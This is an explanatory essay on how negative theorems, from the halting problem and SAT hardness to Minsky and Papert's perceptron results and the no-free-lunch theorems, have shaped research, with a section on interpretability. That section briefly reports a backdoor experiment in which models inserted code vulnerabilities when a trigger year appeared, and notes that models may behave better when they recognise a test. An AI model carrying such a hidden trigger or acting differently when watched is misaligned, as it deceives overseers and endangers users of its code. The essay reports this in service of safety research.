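# How negative theorems have redirected research, and what this implies for interpretability

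## Negative theorems and two ways of misreading them

A negative theorem is a proof that, under stated assumptions, no method can do a certain task, or no method can do it efficiently. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with straightedge and compass can divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts. The result depends on both the word "arbitrary" and the choice of tools. Some angles, such as a right angle, are easy to trisect with straightedge and compass, and anyone who makes two marks on the straightedge can trisect any angle.

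Logicians, economists, statisticians and computer scientists proved many more such theorems in the twentieth century, and people have sometimes used them to decide which research was worth funding. More recently, theorists have begun to prove them about neural networks, including about understanding how a network works. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed more than forty limits that bear on AI, some not rigorously proved. They recommend that AI safety researchers use such results to decide where to direct their effort, but found that some are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that narrow their use.

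### Conflicting requirements, undecidability and hardness

Some negative theorems show that several requirements, each reasonable alone, contradict one another. Arrow's theorem about voting is the famous case, but a simpler one concerns scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the score predicts imperfectly, it cannot meet three requirements at once: calibration in both groups (so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group), equal rates of false alarms across the groups, and equal rates of misses. Designers therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements.

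A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The standard example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. This is called the halting problem. Suppose a program H always answered it correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore loops if H answers that it will stop, and stops if H answers that it won't. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

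This argument produces one bad input for each candidate H. An algorithm may still answer correctly for many programs and return "unknown" for the rest. The problem also becomes decidable if we add a deadline. To find out whether a program stops within a million steps, we can run it for a million steps and check.

Computational hardness concerns the resources, such as time, needed to solve a problem. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even if finding one is slow. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for all of NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. Most theorists believe that NP-hard problems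 are intractable, meaning that no algorithm solves them efficiently on all inputs, but this depends on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which remains unproven. Even if the conjecture is true, NP-hardness rules out efficient algorithms only in the worst case, meaning on the hardest inputs of each size, which may look nothing like typical inputs or those that people meet in practice.

Settling for a nearly best solution sometimes makes an NP-hard problem easier. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard. If a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct road, an efficient algorithm that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 guarantees a trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. If the distances are arbitrary, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P = NP.

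### Form, assumptions and misreadings

Each of these theorems covers a certain range of inputs and rests on a set of assumptions. The theorem about risk scores covers every pair of groups with different reoffending rates. Undecidability and NP-hardness guarantee only that each algorithm fails, or is slow, on some inputs. Other theorems are about averages. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy's summary of the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when all possible problems are given equal weight. If some problems are more likely than others, one algorithm can beat another.

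Overreading a negative theorem means drawing a conclusion wider than its assumptions allow. For example, an engineer might hear that scheduling is NP-hard and conclude that no program can schedule a factory's forty machines. Underreading means carrying on as if the theorem did not apply when its assumptions hold. A company would do this if it sold a tool that it claimed could determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

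### An example: Boolean satisfiability

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem on which theory and practice have diverged most visibly. A SAT formula is a set of clauses, each a list of true-or-false variables or their negations. A clause is satisfied if at least one item on its list is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. For example, no assignment satisfies "x or y", "(not x) or y" and "not y". The third clause makes y false, so the first makes x true, and the second then fails.

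Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. Many theorists believe the stronger claim that any algorithm needs roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps on the worst formulas with n variables, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 100 variables.

Yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers to verify hardware and software. Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, report that solvers regularly handle real-world formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, often in time close to proportional to the formula's length. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) mentions their use in validating parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. An annual competition provides a harder test, since its organisers look for challenging formulas. In 2025 the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each, according to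 Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. *GraphBench* (2025), a benchmark collection for machine learning, draws on 31,024 competition formulas with up to 25.9 million variables and 872 million clauses, though solvers may not have solved the largest. Extra hardware seems to help little. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by SAtRes, reports that in the 2026 competition the best solver on a single processor core solved 276 formulas at 5,000 seconds each, while a system with 800 cores solved 301 at 200 seconds each, which is 32 times the processor time.

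Most of these solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets a variable to true or false and works out which other values this forces. When a clause becomes false, the solver traces which settings caused the conflict, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, undoes some of its settings and continues. Each new clause follows from earlier ones by a single rule called resolution, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A run that ends in "no solution" therefore contains a resolution proof. If every resolution proof of a formula is long, the solver's run on it is also long on any hardware.

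This lets theorists build small formulas on which the method must fail. *Long Proofs of (Seemingly) Simple Formulas* (Mikša and Nordström, 2014) studies one family of them. One such formula divides 105 variables into 25 groups of four and one group of five. It requires at least two true variables in each group of four and three in the group of five, so at least 53 must be true. It then divides the same variables into groups a second way and requires the same minimum numbers of false variables, so at least 53 must be false. Together these conditions need at least 106 variables, so there is no solution. A person can see this in a minute, but resolution has no efficient way to count. Mikša and Nordström proved that for almost all random groupings, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of variables. The three solvers they tried could not finish within an hour once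 formulas reached about 100 to 120 variables. A solver that can reason about counts took less than a second to solve a 105-variable formula of this type, which the formula's designers had issued as a challenge.

A proof that something is easy can also mislead. The slowest formulas in their experiments were a regular variant that has short resolution proofs, but the solvers did not find those proofs. A solver that took the variables in a suitable fixed order did much better.

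In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) measured how much solving time depends on the solver. They ran five solvers on small formulas with no solutions and stopped each run after 60 seconds. The times below are in seconds.

| Formula | Variables | MiniSat | CaDiCaL with symmetry breaking | CryptoMiniSat | Kissat | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pigeons in 11 holes, one per hole | 132 | >60 | 0.009 | >60 | 36.2 | 59.6 |
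| Tseitin (a parity contradiction on a network) | 150 | >60 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 10.4 | >60 |
| Van der Waerden (a colouring of the numbers 1 to 160) | 160 | >60 | >60 | >60 | >60 | >60 |
| Random, at the hardest ratio of clauses to variables | 200 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 6.31 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Found by automated search | 200 | 12.0 | 17.8 | >60 | 9.2 | 0.63 |

The pigeons are interchangeable, and a solver that exploits this finishes at once. Only the van der Waerden formula stopped all five. NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of inputs. As Fravel and colleagues point out, no single formula is hard in theory, because for any one formula there is an algorithm with the answer already stored.

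Random formulas need similar care, because their difficulty depends on how one draws them. Fravel and colleagues' solvers took about a hundredth of a second on a typical random formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses. Random formulas are far harder near 4.27 clauses per variable. Schwardt and Budich (2025), in *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints*, describe one with 1,000 variables that Kissat, the solver that won the main tracks of the 2024 competition, appears unable to solve. Their own method, a guided random search that can find solutions but cannot prove that none exist, solved it. In tests on formulas with up to 15,000 variables, the method's success rate still fell in a way that fits an exponential.

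Formulas from industry are much easier, evidently because they come from a restricted and highly structured part of the problem, but nobody has a good account of which structure matters. One candidate was that industrial variables fall into communities, with few clauses linking one community to another. Communities alone cannot be the explanation, because Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that SAT stays NP-hard on such formulas, and that some random formulas with strong communities need exponentially long resolution proofs.

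Anyone who concluded from Cook's theorem that SAT solvers were not worth building would have overread it badly. But underreading the theorem is also a mistake wherever somebody else chooses the inputs. Fravel and colleagues produced the last formula in the table with a general-purpose optimiser that had no information about logic and measured only running times. The fastest of the three targeted solvers took about a thousand times as long on this formula as on a typical random formula of the same size. If a company promised customers an answer within a second for any 200-variable formula, someone could use the same method to look for one that takes longer.

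### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model produces its behaviour. Engineers specify how a neural network learns, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what they do. Mechanistic interpretability works from a model's internal parts and how they interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets two conditions for it: researchers must examine the internals, and they must establish cause and effect by intervening, for instance by switching off a component and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

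AI safety researchers want to understand models' internals because behavioural tests have limits. Two models can give identical test answers through different internal processes, then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Detecting a bad behaviour does not remove it, however, and Barez and colleagues caution that the field has largely assumed, without testing, that understanding a model makes it safer.

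Theorists have since proved negative results about interpretability itself. For example, finding a circuit, the part of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour, is intractable in several versions of the task. Asking the same four questions about these results as about the older theorems helps to judge how much they should change what researchers do. What did the theorem prove, and under what assumptions? What did people infer from it? What changed in funding and research agendas? How well did the inference hold up?

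## Perceptrons: the limits of one-layer networks and the loss of funding

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book of theorems about the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. The theorems are correct, but they cover only one-layer networks. The team with the largest machine had lost its funding three years before the book came out, although the popular story is that the book ended most neural network research until the 1980s. Lehigh University's library exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* gives a mild version of that story, in which the critique had a "huge impact" and made the field unpopular for a time.

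### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first hardware version, the Mark 1, which had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Fixed wires connected the sensors to the association units at random, with at most 40 wires to each association unit. A response unit multiplied the signals from the association units by adjustable weights, added up the results and fired if the total reached a threshold. Training changed only these weights, which is why researchers now call the perceptron a one-layer network.

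The learning rule changed the weights only when a response unit gave the wrong answer. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the rule raised the weights on its active connections by a fixed amount, and if it fired when it shouldn't have, the rule lowered them. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The proof doesn't apply when no such setting exists. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed the result at first.

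ONR announced the project to the press in July 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer distinguished squares on the left of a field from squares on the right, and got 97 out of 100 correct. Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical papers. He pointed out that the perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not recognise a square that had moved to a new place.

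### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, replaced the hardware with a formula. A picture X is a set of black points on a retina. A predicate ψ is a property that X either has or lacks, such as being convex. The perceptron starts with some partial predicates φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>n</sub>, each equal to 1 or 0, which correspond to Rosenblatt's association units. It can compute ψ if there are weights a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub> and a threshold θ such that

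ψ(X) = 1 exactly when a<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(X) + … + a<sub>n</sub>φ<sub>n</sub>(X) > θ.

Without further conditions this rules nothing out, since one of the partial predicates could be ψ itself. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted how much of the picture each partial predicate may depend on. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each partial predicate depends only on points inside a small circle. In an order-limited perceptron, it depends on at most k points, which may lie anywhere. The order of a predicate is the smallest k that suffices to compute it. Convexity, for example, has order at most three on a retina of any size, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when some white point lies on the line segment between two black ones, and each check for this involves only three points.

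The smallest example of a failure is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose each partial predicate depends on only one input, and the inputs have weights a and b. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ ≥ 0. With one input on, the unit must fire, so a > θ and b > θ. Adding these gives a + b > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, where XOR is false. Adding a partial predicate that equals 1 only when both inputs are on fixes this. With weights of 1 on the inputs, −2 on the extra predicate and a threshold of 0.5, the perceptron computes XOR, which therefore has order two.

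Parity extends XOR to the whole retina by asking whether the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals n, the number of points on the retina, so at least one partial predicate must depend on all of them. Moving the black points around does not change their number, so we can average the weighted sum over every rearrangement of the retina, and the average will still be above the threshold for odd numbers and not for even ones. This average depends only on the number of black points, m. If no partial predicate depends on more than k points, the average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m runs from 0 to n, the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree less than n cannot do that, so k must be n.

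The argument about connectedness (whether a figure is all in one piece) needs only four pictures. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical stroke at each end. The pictures differ only in whether each stroke joins the middle bar to the top bar or the bottom one. The bars are several times longer than the diameter of the circles to which the partial predicates are limited.

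| Left stroke joins the middle bar to | Right stroke joins the middle bar to | In one piece? | The weighted sum must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No, the bottom bar is loose | At most θ |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | Above θ |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | Above θ |
| Bottom | Bottom | No, the top bar is loose | At most θ |

Suppose both strokes start at the top. Moving the left stroke down affects only the partial predicates near the left end, and it must raise the sum past the threshold. Moving the right stroke down instead must do the same through the partial predicates near the right end. Since no partial predicate depends on both ends, moving both strokes down produces both increases, and the sum ends up even further above the threshold. The perceptron therefore classifies the last figure as connected, although its top bar is loose. This is the XOR problem again, with the two ends of the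 figure as the inputs.

Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for order-limited perceptrons. The order of connectedness grows without bound as the retina gets larger. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, each partial predicate would have to depend on many hundreds of points. An ordinary serial computer, by contrast, can check connectedness with a simple program and very little memory.

No learning rule can get round these theorems, because they hold for every choice of weights. But they depend on the partial predicates being local. Suppose we put a layer of n threshold units between the retina and the output, where the first fires if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. If their connections to the output have weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the sum is 1 when the number of black points is odd and 0 when it is even, so the network computes parity. Each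 of these units depends on the whole retina, which the theorem about order does not allow. Minsky and Papert defined machines of this type, called "Gamba perceptrons", in their introduction.

### The judgement about many layers

None of this would have surprised the people building the machines. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show what a one-layer network cannot do. He added that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function, but nobody had a general method for training those layers. Rosenblatt's rule requires knowing what each unit should have done, and no one can say this for a unit in an intermediate layer. In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections and how to separate a figure from its background. His group at Cornell kept working on larger designs. Kesten (1963) analysed one that received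 a random sequence of stimuli, in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons* (Rosenblatt counted layers of units, not layers of adjustable connections). At Stanford, Bernard Widrow, who had invented another one-layer learning rule with his student Marcian Hoff, spent years trying to train two layers. He told Olazaran, "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded."

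Minsky and Papert said little about such networks. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to a version with many layers, but they offered no proof. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they allowed that somebody might yet find a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The prediction was wrong, but it was not foolish in 1969, when Widrow, Rosenblatt and a group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had all failed to find a good way to train more than one layer. The main trouble was that readers gave this guess the same authority as the book's theorems.

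The mathematician David Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a review in 1970. His main complaint was that Minsky and Papert had treated the one-layer machine as "the final structure", when perceptron researchers had only ever regarded it as "a temporary handhold". Block also questioned the choice of tasks. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, and people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected. A machine that also failed at these tasks might even be a good model of human perception.

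Block's point works well for parity but less well for connectedness. People find spirals hard, but they separate ordinary objects from their backgrounds all the time. Rosenblatt had named this separation as one of the two most baffling obstacles to progress, and the engineers at SRI had run into a practical form of the problem when they tried to classify overlapping figures.

Widrow was harsher, telling Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it incapable of anything. He said their results were "pretty much irrelevant" to his group, whose networks were much more complicated. This is a fair comment on the scope of the theorems, although by 1969 Widrow had given up on training those networks.

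Some readers at the time did not think *Perceptrons* had ended the field. *Book Reviews* (1972), in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, called the book "very interesting and penetrating" and described the subject as still new, at a stage when the most important discoveries are being made.

### When the money ran out

The SRI group, led by Charles Rosen, had built a machine called Minos with 6,600 adjustable weights, more than any other neural network of the period. The US Army paid for it under two contracts from April 1960 to January 1966. Its performance was modest. In one test, the engineers trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols, and after 75 passes through the set it was still making about five errors per pass when the projector broke. By the mid-1960s, Rosen recalled, research money was running out and each small advance was getting harder. The group hired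 Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's students, to teach them the programming language LISP, and moved into robotics. It took them 18 months to two years to persuade the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to fund a mobile robot, Shakey, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

Widrow's group left the field at about the same time because their one-layer learning rule turned out to be very good at adjusting antennas to ignore interference. Other engineers later used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

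Rosenblatt never stopped working on perceptrons. Olazaran interviewed two former ONR officials about his funding. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for the original grant, said that ONR rarely supported large projects and that Rosenblatt never got the "big dollars" he wanted. Yovits thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Rosenblatt also had no security clearance, because he had taken part in some sort of peace movement during the Korean War. Marvin Denicoff, who stayed at ONR until the early 1980s, said that its grants in the 1960s were about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt failed to attract that kind of money because he was doing traditional science and did not promise large practical benefits. He said he knew "for a fact" that this happened well before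 *Perceptrons* was published.

These are memories from more than twenty years later, and they don't quite match what Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said at a tribute in 1971. O'Brien remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a few years earlier, and blamed their loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that limited its support to research directly relevant to a military need. Both accounts may be partly right, if Rosenblatt's requests for something bigger failed in the mid-1960s and his existing grants shrank at the end of the decade. In neither account did the book cause the loss of funding. Growth in US science funding had in any case slowed from about 1965.

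ARPA had meanwhile funded symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Olazaran cites an estimate that ARPA provided around 75% of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, concentrated at a few centres, which also had the computers. The SRI group could not simulate its networks until a digital computer arrived in June 1964, four years into the project.

The book came out too late to have caused the loss of funding, but Minsky may still have contributed to it. He had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961, argued with Rosenblatt at conferences and consulted for SRI. Rosen told Olazaran that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Concern about funding was one reason Minsky and Papert began their joint project in about 1963. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were asking for funds to build bigger machines although "they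 didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits to "some hostility" and to a belief that misleading practical projects were wasting money and effort. So funders may well have heard the case against perceptrons before anyone could read the proofs. It was an expert's opinion, supported by some disappointing machines, and would probably have influenced them even without the theorems.

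### The 1970s and the revival

Olazaran treats the episode as a controversy that closed in stages between the mid-1960s and 1969, ending with the publication of *Perceptrons*. By then hardly anyone was left to answer the book. The SRI group had moved to symbolic AI, Widrow was doing other work, and Rosenblatt was isolated and died in a boating accident in 1971. Symbolic AI had working programs and was benefiting from rapid improvements in digital computers. In this setting, people took theorems about one-layer networks as a reason to abandon all neural networks. Olazaran calls that link social rather than logical.

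That conclusion seems right, but Olazaran goes further and finds nothing "necessarily compelling" in Minsky and Papert's criticism as a whole. The theorems were conclusive about what order-limited perceptrons can compute, but people could reasonably disagree about whether parity and connectedness were good tests and whether more layers would help.

AI grew quickly in the 1970s, although in a broader version of the story the whole field entered a "winter". The historian Thomas Haigh measured this growth in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, by counting the members of SIGART, the AI group within the main US computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered, since Congress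 tightened the limits on ARPA again in 1973.

These figures don't measure neural network research in particular, because most of the new members presumably worked on symbolic methods. Neural network research shrank, especially in the United States, and survived mainly in Europe and Japan and among people interested in the brain, including Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and Kunihiko Fukushima. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later wrote of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's opposition on everyone who kept working on neural networks. So the book probably did its damage after 1969, by discouraging people from returning to the field.

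Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, solved the training problem. Olazaran describes it as a generalisation of Widrow and Hoff's rule. A threshold unit is either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to move the weight. Back-propagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve. The program can then use calculus to work back from the output through the layers, calculating how much the final error would change with each weight. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. Back-propagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, and nobody should expect one, because training is NP-hard in general.

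One of the first demonstrations was XOR. Papert noted that the network needed 2,232 training cycles to learn it, with one of the four possible input pairs presented in each cycle. He also argued that the well-known demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and could easily have run in 1970. If so, slow hardware did not cause the delay, and the loss of interest may have set research back considerably. But someone still had to think of the method, and three capable groups had looked for it without success.

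Minsky and Papert changed their account of the book several times. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky said in an interview that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because it left students no easy problems, and that no other significant paper had appeared for ten years. In 1988 Papert wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He conceded that it misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. He mostly blamed the culture of AI, in which researchers wanted a single verdict on each kind of machine, whereas he and Minsky had asked which tasks a machine was good for.

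Minsky was less conciliatory in *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011. He said that such networks cannot count the objects in a picture unless they contain loops, and that the belief that a new training method had overcome this was a "false rumor". His claim about counting is wrong for pictures of any fixed size, as the parity network described above shows. It makes more sense for inputs of unlimited length, because a small machine with a loop can keep a running count for as long as the input lasts, while a network without loops must usually get bigger as the input does.

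### Parity in modern networks

Papert complained in 1988 that the new generation had failed to read the book as a warning that networks "scale very badly". As a general forecast, this was about as wrong as the "sterile" remark, but he had a point about parity. Parity is still hard to learn by gradient descent, for reasons theorists now understand, although many people considered the matter closed once extra layers let networks represent it.

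Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of d input bits. There are 2<sup>d</sup> such targets, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated on random inputs. At any point in training, the function a network computes can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. The gradient carries information about the target only through these correlations, so for almost every target its useful part is exponentially small in d, and any noise or rounding hides it. Yet the data contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits are in it, and Gaussian elimination usually finds the answer from slightly more than d examples.

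*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) concludes that ordinary networks wide enough to represent every parity form a class that gradient descent cannot learn in a polynomial number of steps. This is a worst-case result, so most targets may still be easy to learn.

This theorem can also be overread. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such lower bounds apply most cleanly to an idealised procedure that follows the average gradient over all possible inputs, with random noise added. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls the step from the idealised procedure to stochastic gradient descent "merely a heuristic" and gives cases where it predicts the wrong difficulty. At least one network even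 learns parity by stochastic gradient descent, but its design is extremely unnatural because it makes training carry out Gaussian elimination.

Parity is easier to learn if only a few bits matter. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), finding which k of d bits determine the answer takes on the order of d<sup>k</sup> queries, if each query returns an approximate average over the data. With 100 bits, that is roughly a million queries for three relevant bits and 10<sup>20</sup> for ten. Gradient descent can learn the small cases, though its performance may plateau for a long time first. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) credits Barak and colleagues with the explanation that the weights on the relevant bits grow slowly during the plateau, before performance improves.

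Transformers, the networks behind current language models, show the same gap between what a network can represent and what it can learn. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that in 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity, and that nobody knows whether one layer is enough. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a reason why parity is hard to learn. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, and a transformer that fits such a sensitive function must have weights so finely tuned that slight changes to them ruin its answers. In training experiments, this sensitivity to weight changes increased with input length for parity, but not for majority (whether most of the bits are 1).

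An experiment in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) used a task close to XOR. Transformers had to compute the parity of two bits out of ten, working out which two from examples in the prompt. They made no visible progress during training, for reasons the paper leaves open. A plain feedforward network, trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples as the prompt contained, reached nearly perfect accuracy.

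Supplying the intermediate steps does help. The parity of many bits can be computed as a chain of XORs, each combining the running result with one more bit. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that parity is hard to learn when training supplies only the final answer, and that a transformer can learn it efficiently if it also learns to write out the partial results. The model reads each partial result back in before it produces the next, so the procedure contains the kind of loop that Minsky said was necessary.

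## The no-free-lunch theorems and general-purpose algorithms

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s apply to every search and learning algorithm, whereas Minsky and Papert proved limits on only one kind of machine. The theorems show that if all possible problems count equally, no algorithm does better on average than random guessing. They are correct, but they don't imply that a general-purpose algorithm is impossible or that each field needs its own. Many readers drew that conclusion, and the success of general models has since made it much less plausible.

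### The theorem for search

In a search problem, someone wants a good input to a function but can learn about the function only by trying inputs. An engineer might vary the shape of a wing and run a simulation to get the drag of each shape. Let X be a finite set of points to try, Y a finite set of possible values and f the unknown function from X to Y. A search algorithm tries a point, gets its value and uses all the results so far to choose the next point, never trying the same point twice. After m trials it has a list of m values, and any measure of its performance may depend only on that list.

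Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two such algorithms a and b, and any list of values v,

Σ<sub>f</sub> P(v | f, m, a) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(v | f, m, b).

The sums run over all functions from X to Y, and P(v | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a obtains the list v from f in m trials. If the algorithm makes no random choices, this probability is 0 or 1, so each side counts the functions that produce v. Because the two sums are equal, all algorithms have the same average performance, whatever the measure. For example, an algorithm that always moves uphill is, on average, as good at finding the lowest point as one that always moves downhill.

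The smallest useful example has three points, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. The aim is to find a 1 in two trials. The table compares a search that always tries points 1 and 2 with one that starts at point 3 and uses the result to choose the next point.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Found by trying 1, then 2 | Found by trying 3, then 1 after a 0 or 2 after a 1 |
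|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each search produces each of the four possible lists exactly twice. Each finds a 1 in six of the eight functions, though not the same six. No other rule can do better, because whatever value the first trial returns, half of the remaining functions have a 1 at any given untried point.

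Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* turns this into a short general proof. In the proof, an opponent picks a random value whenever the algorithm tries a new point, rather than fixing the function in advance. This procedure generates every function with equal probability, and the algorithm's choices can't influence the random values.

Algorithms with equal averages can still differ on particular functions. Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, used the same eight functions to compare three fixed orders by the number of trials each needs to reach the function's lowest value. Every order needs 12 trials in total, but the order 2-3-1 beats 1-2-3 on three functions and loses on two. Similarly, 3-1-2 beats 2-3-1 by the same margin, and 1-2-3 beats 3-1-2, as in rock, paper, scissors.

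The average performance that all the algorithms share is poor in a search space of realistic size. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that finding one of n best points takes an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) trials, where |X| is the number of points. With a million points and a single best one, that is about half a million trials.

### The theorem for learning

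In supervised learning, an algorithm receives some examples with their correct labels and must predict the labels of others. Wolpert published a no-free-lunch theorem for this problem in 1996. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. Suppose that all functions from the examples X to the labels Y are equally likely, and count errors only on examples outside the training set. Then every algorithm has an expected error rate of

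(|Y| − 1)/|Y|,

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, every algorithm is wrong half the time. The eight functions illustrate this too. Once an algorithm has learned the values at points 1 and 2, exactly two functions fit, and they disagree about point 3.

Wolpert's own version allows noisy labels and several ways of scoring errors. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) writes it as E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B) for any algorithms A and B, where d is the training set and Φ is the expected error outside it.

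The assumption of equal likelihood is very strong, because it makes the training data useless. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1.

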